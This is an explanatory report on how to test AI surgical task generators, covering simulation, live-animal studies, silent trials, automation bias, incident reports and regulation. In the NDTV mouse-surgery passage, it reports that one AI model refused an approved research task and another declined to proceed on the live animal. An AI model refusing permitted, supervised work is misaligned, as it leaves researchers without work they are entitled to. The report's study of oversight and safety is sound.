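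*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* provides some evidence on whether the wrist cameras help. Without them, SRT-H succeeded in 7 of 9 attempts at three tasks on the real robot, whereas the full system had completed the same three tasks on the left tube in all 24 attempts. The difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07), and the two setups may have differed in other ways.

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, the rabbit appendix study, gives clearer figures on what recordings miss. Before operating on live animals, the team compared 31 designs of its executor in a physics simulator modelled on a dead rabbit's organs, running each one 16 times. The five versions below differ only in how many layers of the image-processing network the team retrained. Prediction error is the difference between the model's movements and the recorded surgeon's. A violation means the instrument's shaft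 moved more than 10 mm from its entry point, which happens when the robot pushes too hard. In a full approach, the robot lifts the appendix, reaches the cutting site and closes the jaws on tissue without a violation.

| Layers retrained | Prediction error on recordings | Runs with a violation | Runs with a full approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
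| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

Violations became more common as the prediction error fell, so a developer who chose by prediction error would have picked the version with the most violations. The version with the fewest violations wasn't the best either, because its jaws barely took hold of the tissue. A robot can avoid pushing too hard by doing nothing, so the team chose the version that completed the most approaches.

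These five versions test movement, but another comparison in the same simulator tests the choice of task. The executor needs to be told which of four phases the operation is in: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting. When the simulator supplied the correct phase, the chosen executor made a full approach in 81% of runs. When a model trained on the recorded demonstrations predicted the phase from video, the same executor did so in 25%. Training the phase model on images from the simulator raised this to 38%. With 16 runs per test, the difference between 25% and 38% could easily be chance, but the drop from 81% to 25% is too large to attribute to chance.

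### Longer sequences

A robot's success rate can fall quickly over a longer sequence. Nelson and colleagues trained the robot model GR00T-H on the Open-H collection and tested it on Haworth and colleagues' stitching benchmark, which uses a silicone pad. In all 20 attempts, the robot picked up the needle and passed it to the other arm. It pushed the needle through the pad in 12 and finished the whole stitch, including the knot, in five. Three other models never completed a stitch. With only 20 attempts, GR00T-H's true completion rate could be anywhere from 9% to 49%. The score measures how far each attempt got, so it doesn't separate a wrong choice of task from a badly executed one.

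Nelson and colleagues also report an average success rate of 64% over a 29-step stitching sequence on pork belly. They tried each step ten times and averaged the 29 success rates, so the figure is not the share of stitches completed. They list the results for 18 of the steps, and multiplying those rates gives about one complete stitch in 5,600 attempts, even if the other 11 steps never fail. That estimate is rough because it assumes independent errors and no retries, but it shows that an average over steps is a poor measure of success at a whole procedure. The two steps in which the robot cuts the thread were among the worst, at 2 and 3 successes out of 10.

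During the tests, the instruments wore down and the team had to replace wrist cameras with slightly different ones. An older model, ACT, then did worse than it had in its original benchmark tests. A hospital robot will also wear, so a good result from a new machine may not last.

### Abnormal gallbladders

SRT-H's team left abnormal organs out of the training data, so SRT-H's results are weak evidence of how it would perform on them. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on such organs, in which the duct and artery had switched sides or the dissection was incomplete. The robot had to cut a duct or artery that already had three clips on it.

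Each model had two versions. One learned only from demonstrations on a plastic gallbladder. The other also learned from videos in Hansen and colleagues' collection, which show pig organs, with the scissors' movements estimated from the images. The table gives the number of successes in 20 attempts.

| Model | Training | Plastic | Normal pig organs | Abnormal pig organs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Plastic only | 16 | 3 | 3 |
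| ACT | Plastic and videos | 17 | 14 | 10 |
| π0 | Plastic only | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| π0 | Plastic and videos | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| GR00T-H | Plastic only | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| GR00T-H | Plastic and videos | 14 | 11 | 10 |

A test on plastic alone would have greatly overstated how well the models perform on real tissue. ACT and GR00T-H each succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts on the plastic they had trained on, but in only 3 or 4 on normal pig organs. Chen and colleagues report that the models trained only on plastic sometimes approached the wrong tube, and that this happened less often after training on the videos. Approaching the wrong tube is the most important error in the test, but the table combines it with all other failures.

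With the videos, the three models together succeeded in 32 of 60 attempts on normal organs and 24 of 60 on abnormal ones. A drop was expected, but a difference of this size could be due to chance.

The testers also stopped any attempt that seemed likely to damage tissue and counted it as a failure. This protected the organ for the next attempt, but it meant that a person was intercepting dangerous movements. A safety evaluation should report how often testers stepped in, and why.

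Chen and colleagues' test has no task generator, since every attempt begins with the instruction to cut. For the organs with incomplete dissection, a good generator would propose more dissection, but a clean cut still counts as a success in the test. A team could adapt the experiment by giving a generator the same organs before anyone places a clip and recording whether it proposes more dissection or proposes clipping immediately.

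### Live animals, from STAR to the rabbit operations

In 2022, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitched together two ends of a live pig's small bowel under a surgeon's supervision. STAR was built by a team that included Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University, who also worked on SRT-H. According to The Robot Report, STAR needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan, which Krieger compared to teaching a robot to drive along a carefully mapped route. The operation is evidence that a robot can stitch living tissue accurately, but it didn't test whether a model can choose the next task.

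In 2025, Long and colleagues tested simulation-trained models in a live animal. According to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, their robot did three assisting tasks (holding tissue aside, picking up gauze and placing a clip) and didn't use electrosurgery, which cuts and seals tissue with an electric current.

The rabbit study, from September 2026, used electrosurgery. The team trained its executor on 849 demonstrations from four live rabbits and then operated on four others. The surgeon placed the instruments, pressed a key to select each phase and could take back control at any time. In three rabbits, the robot went from the first approach to the final cut in a single run of 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the model had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the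 week of observation.

With no injuries in three completed operations, the upper limit on the injury rate is still 63%. The team had planned to let its phase model select the phases, but the model failed in tests on a dead rabbit. It was designed to move only forward through the phases, so it couldn't undo an early mistake, and it typically reached the last phase, cutting, within about 11 seconds.

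The phase model kept running during the live operations and still supplied estimates of timing, so the team could compare its choice of phase with the surgeon's. The two agreed at only 24.6% of steps, about the same as the 25% expected from random guesses among four phases. The team attributes the failure to the endoscope, whose images differed from those in the training recordings. This result matters most for a task generator, but readers could easily miss it behind a headline of "three out of four operations completed".

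The study's precautions around the electric current would also suit a task generator. The current could flow only if the model's signal was strong enough, two requests came in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed and the operator had given permission. The jaws were closed in all 108 samples taken while the model was firing the current.

Before the live operations, the team also used replay to look for specific dangerous errors. The team set limits in advance and checked the model on recordings it hadn't been trained on. The model fired the current when the surgeon hadn't at a rate of 1.9%, below the limit of 5%, and failed to fire at a rate of 3.2%, below the limit of 30%. The stricter limit on false firing makes sense because a false firing can burn tissue, while a missed one delays the operation. A tester could set similar limits for premature "clip" and "cut" proposals.

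### What a removed organ cannot show

A cut artery in a removed organ doesn't bleed. The SRT-H team put red dye on one organ to imitate blood, and the robot still performed well, although its training data included no such example. The dye tests whether the model can handle a change of colour, but blood from a cut artery would also keep flowing, cover the duct and force the surgeon to deal with it before doing anything else.

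Even a change in appearance can affect a robot's performance. Chen and colleagues had robots pick up a needle from different surfaces. GR00T-H, a model trained with surgical videos, succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts on a stitching pad, 10 on pig liver and gallbladder, and 7 on chicken breast with fake blood.

A removed organ doesn't move with breathing. In a patient, the duct may shift between the image the model sees and the moment the clip closes. SRT-H's low-level policy plans about two seconds of motion at a time, so it could aim at the duct's earlier position. Tests on live animals can expose this problem, along with bleeding and any leaks or infections that develop over the following days. On SRT-H's training organs, a clamp on the duct kept bile from escaping, so even a badly placed clip would not have caused a leak.

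Healthy animals don't have the inflamed and scarred gallbladders in which surgeons most often injure the bile duct, so even a series of pig operations without errors would leave those cases untested.

A live animal would also expose a gap in SRT-H's list of 17 tasks. If the cystic artery started to bleed, the right response might be to apply suction, press on the vessel or call the surgeon, but none of the tasks covers these actions. A developer would have to add them, with demonstrations, before a live trial could measure how well the generator responds to bleeding.

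## Trials and incident reports from live operating rooms

No published trial appears to have tested a surgical task generator on patients, either by showing its proposals to a surgeon or by having a robot carry them out. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a survey of AI and robots in surgery, lists SRT-H under experiments on pig organs outside the body. The model it lists for anticipating the course of an operation used recorded datasets.

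Recognition models are further along. Cosma and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 for AI that identifies anatomy or checks safety in gallbladder removal, and examined 39 studies closely. Of these, 24 only tested a model offline on its developers' own data, eight tested on data from later dates or other hospitals, six ran a model live in the operating room, and one followed its system in routine use. None showed fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients.

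The system in routine use, SurgSmart, scores how well surgeons achieve the critical view of safety. After three hospitals introduced it, the scores rose, and 15 of 18 surgeons improved. The study had no comparison group, so the surgeons may have improved because they knew their videos would be scored.

*Action-grounded tissue affordance enables anticipatory auto-framing that lowers surgeon cognitive workload* (2026) describes what may be the live system most like a task generator. The system predicts which tissue the surgeon will work on and frames the camera view to suit. The team compared surgeons' workload with and without it during real operations, using a questionnaire and recordings of brain activity. A bad prediction briefly gives the surgeon a poor view, which is much easier to correct than a clip on the wrong duct.

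The same team's eye-tracking recordings of gallbladder removal may overrepresent easy cases. The team recorded 26 operations when it was convenient, and the median annotated operating time was only 15 minutes.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on live video during real operations, but the surgical team doesn't see its output. This exposes faults that replay can miss. If the trial includes every eligible patient, the model must handle operations nobody would have chosen for a dataset. It must also work with the hospital's current cameras and video that freezes or drops out.

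Running a generator live also shows its total delay. Pan cites a model for outlining polyps that processed more than 180 frames per second on a benchmark, but warns that the time from capturing an image to displaying the result is what matters in an operating room. That time includes moving the video between machines. If a generator takes four seconds in total, its instruction to clip the duct is based on an image from four seconds earlier, and the surgeon may have let go of the duct since then.

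The surgical silent trials so far have been small. In the trial Cosma and colleagues describe, SurgFlow received a second copy of the video stream during three operations, with its predictions hidden. *Active learning for extracting surgomic features in robot-assisted minimally invasive esophagectomy* reports test runs at Heidelberg university hospital with a model that detects features such as instruments, blood and smoke. The system processed 12 frames per second, and the team hid the results from the surgeon during and after the operation. These runs show that the equipment can work, but they are too small to measure how often a model makes dangerous errors.

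Neither account compares the model's live accuracy with its earlier accuracy on recordings. Tests at new hospitals give some idea of the drop to expect. EndoDigest finds the moment when the surgeon divides the cystic duct and extracts a short video clip so that a reviewer can check the critical view. Cosma and colleagues report that 91% of its clips were good enough for this in the original test of 100 videos, compared with 75% of 144 clips in a later study at four centres. The average timing error rose from 63 to 124 seconds.

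GoNoGoNet also performed worse in the later comparison with six surgeons than in internal testing. Its F1 score fell from 0.70 to 0.58 for the safe zone but only from 0.83 to 0.80 for the dangerous zone, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

Some live results look much better. In 40 planned gallbladder removals, one model judged in real time whether the surgeon had achieved the critical view. It agreed with the surgeon in 33 of the 34 operations where the surgeon reported achieving the view, and in all six where the surgeon reported not achieving it. For a task generator, the more dangerous error is to treat an incomplete view as complete, and only those six operations could reveal that error. Six correct answers are compatible with an error rate as high as 39%. In another study of 40 operations, the model detected the view every time and three blinded surgeons agreed, so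 the study could not measure how often the model mistakes an incomplete view for a complete one.

The high success rate in these operations is a reason for caution. The surgeons in the first study reported achieving the view in 85% of cases, whereas only 4.3% of 431 videos in a SurgSmart study showed the complete view. Easier patients or a more generous standard in the first study could explain part of this gap.

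A silent trial shares the main weakness of replay. The model's proposals don't affect the operation, so independent surgeons still have to judge what an early "clip" would have done. But the trial can collect information that most recordings lack. A researcher can ask the surgeon right after the operation whether the gallbladder felt stuck, and check weeks later whether the patient had a bile leak.

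The team also has to decide in advance what to do if the hidden model proposes stopping just before the surgeon makes a dangerous cut. An observer who sees the proposal must either stay silent and risk allowing an injury or give the surgeon untested advice. The team can avoid this dilemma by reviewing the proposals only after the operation, but the consent form should then tell patients that no one will be watching the output during surgery.

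### When surgeons see the advice

Showing surgeons the proposals makes it possible to measure interception, the third factor in the risk chain, but it also changes how surgeons behave. They may follow a wrong proposal, ignore a good one after too many false alarms, or watch the anatomy less closely because the model appears to be monitoring it. Cosma and colleagues call these risks automation bias, alert fatigue and false reassurance.

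Most experiments with surgeons have measured how much good advice helps. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, trained on 73 videos, that highlights an "alert zone" near the main bile duct where surgeons should not cut. Cosma and colleagues report that an alert-zone system raised the share of correct choices of where to cut from 58% to 90% in a randomised pilot experiment using videos.

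In the experiment by Endo and colleagues, most of the changes surgeons made to their landmark marks after seeing the model's output improved safety. The rest, about 8% of all the marks, did not improve it and may have made some marks worse.

No published study seems to have given surgeons deliberately wrong task proposals and counted how many they rejected. Cosma and colleagues say future studies should measure, among other things, recovery from deliberately selected model failures.

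*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 breast X-rays with help from what they believed was an AI system. The advice was correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of images correctly when the advice was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced.

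Surgeons might do better, because they can feel the tissue and keep dissecting until the anatomy is clearer. But they also work under time pressure, and they may not be able to undo an error the way a radiologist can correct a report. The experiment may even underestimate the problem, because readers who get wrong advice on 30% of images have reason to become suspicious, whereas a surgeon using a generator that is wrong 1% of the time may stop checking it.

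An invented example shows how much a surgeon's response to wrong advice matters. Suppose a surgeon working without the generator makes a dangerous choice at 0.5% of hazardous moments. The generator is right 99% of the time, and its good advice prevents half of the surgeon's errors.

| Wrong proposals that the surgeon follows | Dangerous choices per hazardous moment |
|---|---|
| No generator | 0.50% |
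| 10% | 0.35% |
| 25% | 0.50% |
| 40% | 0.65% |

The generator makes surgery safer if surgeons follow one in ten of its wrong proposals and more dangerous if they follow four in ten, with a break-even point of about 25%. The drop of 36 percentage points among the most experienced radiologists would be above that point. Testing the generator alone can't show whether surgeons at a given hospital will follow more or fewer of its wrong proposals than the break-even rate.

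A simulator or recorded video is the right place to measure how often surgeons miss wrong proposals, because deliberately showing them one during a real operation would be unethical. A tester could recruit 20 surgeons and hide three wrong proposals among 100 sound ones for each. If the surgeons rejected all 60 wrong proposals, the upper limit on the share they miss would be about 5%, or somewhat higher because answers from the same surgeon aren't independent.

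A live trial provides more realistic evidence than recorded procedures do, but much less of it. If a generator makes a dangerous proposal in one operation in 20, then 200 operations will produce about ten. Even if the surgeons intercept all ten, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit).

The display can make errors easier or harder to intercept. Cosma and colleagues advise developers to hide the output when the model is uncertain and to avoid any wording that seems to authorise cutting. Task generators are particularly prone to this wording problem because an instruction such as "clip" sounds like permission. "Check that only two structures enter the gallbladder" would give the surgeon something to verify instead.

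*Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* describes a display for stomach surgery that surgeons turn on and off as needed, which reduces clutter and false alarms. But most bile duct injuries seem to start with a visual illusion, and a surgeon who is confident about the wrong duct has no reason to turn on the display. A warning against clipping should therefore appear automatically.

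In a test of one model that uses a fluorescent dye to detect the common bile duct, Cosma and colleagues calculate that the model reported the duct in 25 of the 31 video clips where it was absent. A surgeon who gets that many false alarms will probably start to ignore the model's alarms, including the correct ones.

### Approving each irreversible step

When a robot carries out the proposals, a person needs time to intercept them. The simplest way to provide it is to make the robot wait for approval before every clip and cut.

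NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation* describes a recent experiment on a mouse, relying largely on an account by the head of the company that ran it. According to the article, an AI agent chose one of 19 gene therapies for epilepsy, worked out where in the brain to inject it and controlled the rig that held the needle. A human surgeon opened the skull. A veterinarian approved every irreversible step and held a switch that could cut the motors' power.

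At one point, the agent calculated a target of 34 mm on an axis where the rig could travel only 30 mm. The software's safety check blocked the movement, and the agent refused to keep trying even when the operator asked it to. This happened because someone had moved the rig by hand during a pause, so the controller no longer had the correct position.

The generator was right to refuse, but the check worked because the target happened to fall outside the rig's range. With the same fault and a target at 25 mm, the needle might have gone to the wrong place without triggering any check. The veterinarian might not have caught the error either, because the planned coordinates would have looked normal. An approver needs to see independent evidence, such as the needle's position on camera.

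The result also depended on which model the team used. NDTV reports that one AI model refused the task, another completed a practice run but declined to operate on the live animal, and a third went ahead with the operation. A hospital that replaces the model behind a task generator therefore can't assume the new one will stop in the same situations.

### Introducing a generator in stages

Surgeons have a standard framework for testing new techniques, called IDEAL after its five stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. A few patients have the new operation first, and larger groups follow if the results are good enough. Surgical teams have started to use IDEAL for AI systems, though it was not designed for them.

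*First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* describes a study at the first stage. The AI outlines anatomy during surgery on the pituitary, a gland under the brain. The team planned to enrol six adults having standard elective operations by one surgeon, and excluded patients who had recently had revision surgery. Staff practised on a realistic simulator and learned about the system's limitations beforehand. The AI's computer took its video from the main monitor rather than the video processor, so that a fault could not interrupt the surgeon's picture. The output appeared on a second screen that the team otherwise hardly used.

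Six patients are too few to show that the system is safe. The study's purpose was to find practical problems and safety concerns, and to collect the team's comments, before more patients were involved.

*IDEAL–compliant implementation of the Dexter® surgical robot in cholecystectomy* (Dohmen, Weber and colleagues, 2024) shows what the next two stages can look like for gallbladder removal. The Dexter robot has no task generator, and a surgeon controls it throughout. Six surgeons each completed at least 20 hours of simulation. A surgeon had to assist in at least five operations before leading one. A specialist from the manufacturer attended every operation.

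The team operated on 20 patients, excluding emergencies and people with severe obesity or serious heart, lung or liver disease. Surgeons also looked inside the abdomen first and excluded anyone with severe inflammation or unclear anatomy. These precautions are sensible for early patients, but they exclude the cases in which a task generator would have to propose stopping.

None of the 20 patients had a bile duct injury, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. One patient bled from an artery after the surgeon separated old scar tissue, and needed a second operation. The team reported no complications related to the device. A trial of a task generator would need a rule for deciding whether a complication is related to the model, because a model that proposed the step before a bleed may have contributed to it. Recording every proposal and the surgeon's response would give reviewers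 the evidence they need to decide.

Average operating time fell from 130.5 minutes in the first ten patients to 99.7 in the second ten. Surgeons will also learn to use a task generator, but practice could make them less safe if they come to trust it too much. Evaluators should therefore measure how often surgeons intercept its errors in the first month and again later.

The following plan applies the IDEAL stages to a generator that advises a surgeon. The numbers and rules are illustrative.

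| Stage | Patients and display | What the team counts | When the team pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial, before IDEAL | All eligible patients; hidden output | Dangerous proposals, missed stops, delay, lost video | Dangerous proposals in 3 of the first 20 operations |
| Idea | About six low-risk patients; second screen | Every proposal and the surgeon's response | The surgeon starts to follow a dangerous proposal |
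| Development | Ten to 30 patients; changes to the software allowed | Faults and near misses for each version | A fault returns after a fix |
| Exploration | Several hospitals, including inflamed gallbladders; fixed software | Interception by difficulty and by surgeon, needless stops, bailouts | Interception falls below a level set in advance |
| Assessment | Randomised comparison | Injuries, repeat operations, bailouts | An independent committee finds evidence of harm |
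| Long-term study | All users | Injury rates, and faults after each update | The injury rate rises after an update |

At every stage with visible proposals, the team should also stop after any bile duct injury until independent surgeons have reviewed it. This will sometimes stop a harmless system, but protecting the next patient justifies that. Bile duct injuries of all kinds usually occur in 0.4% of planned operations, so a series of 20 has an 8% chance of including at least one even if the generator has no effect.

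The rule for the silent trial can be checked in the same way. A generator that makes dangerous proposals in one operation in 20 has about an 8% chance of making them in three or more of the first 20 operations, and so of failing the rule. For a generator that makes them in one operation in four, the chance is 91%.

DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline from 2022, covers small early studies in which clinicians use an AI system on real patients. Researchers who follow it report how they trained the users, how often the users disagreed with the system and why, what errors occurred, and how the system changed during the study. It sets no stopping rules, so a team can follow it fully and still continue a study for too long. For later randomised trials, Cosma and colleagues recommend the SPIRIT-AI guideline for the protocol and the CONSORT-AI guideline for the report.

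Researchers have completed randomised trials of other AI systems during surgery. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning approaches for patient safety in complex surgery* describes the HYPE trial, which tested an early warning of low blood pressure in 60 patients. A measure combining the depth and duration of low blood pressure was 0.10 with the warning and 0.44 without it. Pan describes the RIDERS trial, in which surgeons used an AI-driven three-dimensional overlay to help remove cancer while sparing nearby nerves. With the overlay, fewer patients had cancer at the edge of the removed tissue in the spared area, but only 82 of the 136 enrolled reached the 12-month follow-up.

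Sixty patients were enough for HYPE because blood pressure often falls during surgery and monitors record it continuously. Bile duct injuries are so rare that a trial would need about 11,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the injury rate from 0.4% to 0.2%. Cosma and colleagues suggest several designs, including randomising whole hospitals, which would require more patients but prevent surgeons from carrying habits learned with the generator into operations without it. They also suggest linking trials to registries, which would make it cheaper to follow so many patients.

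### What incident reports can establish

Once a device is on sale, incident reports can reveal failures too rare to appear in a trial. They are much less useful for estimating how often those failures happen or proving what caused them.

Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a syndicated Reuters investigation, examines reports on the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. In 2021, the company Acclarent added machine learning to TruDi that identifies parts of the anatomy and proposes the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon selects.

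In the about three years that TruDi was on the market before the change, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the change, it received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. Most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's position. One patient leaked the fluid that surrounds the brain, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

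Both stroke patients have sued. One claims the product was arguably safer before the AI was added, and the other claims the company accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, which Reuters could not verify, and the cases are continuing. Acclarent's owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to the injuries.

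Integra is right that the reports can't prove a causal link, but the increase from about three a year to about 25 is large enough to deserve investigation. The AI may have made the system less accurate, more hospitals may have used TruDi, or staff may have become more likely to report problems after hearing about the AI. A fault in the position tracking, which the AI may not affect, can also make an instrument appear in the wrong place.

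The reports also do not give the number of operations performed, so they cannot establish an injury rate. Ten injuries would be a rate of one in 1,000 if there were 10,000 operations, but one in 20,000 if there were 200,000. The count of ten may also be incomplete, because hospitals may not report every injury. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, and that it sometimes receives several about the same incident.

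Not all complaints about other AI devices have been confirmed as faults. There were at least 16 reports that Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one, and it attributed some of the others to problems displaying data. This review isn't independent either, because Medtronic makes the device. Tuoi Tre News counts at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 across all the AI devices it could identify, and at least 115 of them mention software, algorithms or programming.

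To find out whether an update caused harm, investigators would need the number of operations before and after it, similar patients in both periods, and the device's logs. For a task generator, the log should contain the video, the task it proposed, the software version and what the surgeon did next. Without that log, an injury after bad advice would probably be recorded as the surgeon's mistake, because the surgeon carried out the step.

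Recalls are stronger evidence than individual reports, because a company or regulator has decided that something needs correcting. The investigation cites researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale, who linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests testing before sale missed faults that users soon found, though not every recall involves the AI or an injury.

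### What the FDA and the EU require

Under US law, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device, but the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. A task generator that works from surgical video would therefore need FDA authorisation even if it only displayed advice.

The evidence the FDA requires depends on the route to market. Most devices need only be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Tuoi Tre News reports that most AI devices don't have to be tested on patients, and that manufacturers can cite earlier devices that had no AI. The manufacturer of a system that only displays proposed tasks might try this route by comparing it with existing surgical software. It would be harder to find an equivalent for a robot that chose and carried out its own tasks, and the FDA could require a full application with clinical evidence.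 A US team also needs approval from the FDA and an ethics board before testing a device that poses a serious risk to patients.

Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries to which it may have contributed, and malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they recurred. The manufacturer can also agree on a plan with the FDA for certain software changes, and then make those changes without a new application. For a task generator, the plan should require the developer to repeat the hazard tests after each retraining.

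The FDA's ability to check this evidence has shrunk. According to the investigation, a unit that assessed AI devices lost about 15 of its 40 scientists in early 2025. The unit's staff had tried to "break" the models by testing them in many clinical situations. The Department of Health and Human Services says that the FDA applies the same standards to AI as to other products and is still recruiting specialists.

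The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation for every device. The manufacturer can base it partly on published evidence about an equivalent device, but the rules on equivalence are strict. The highest-risk devices normally need their own clinical investigations. Software falls into a higher risk class if its advice could lead to serious harm, and an independent body must then assess it before sale. A generator that proposes clipping and cutting would probably fall into one of the two highest classes. After sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting clinical data and must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days.

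The EU's AI Act will add requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, but these don't apply to medical devices yet. The Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A manufacturer could help show that it meets this requirement with an experiment in which surgeons have to reject wrong proposals.
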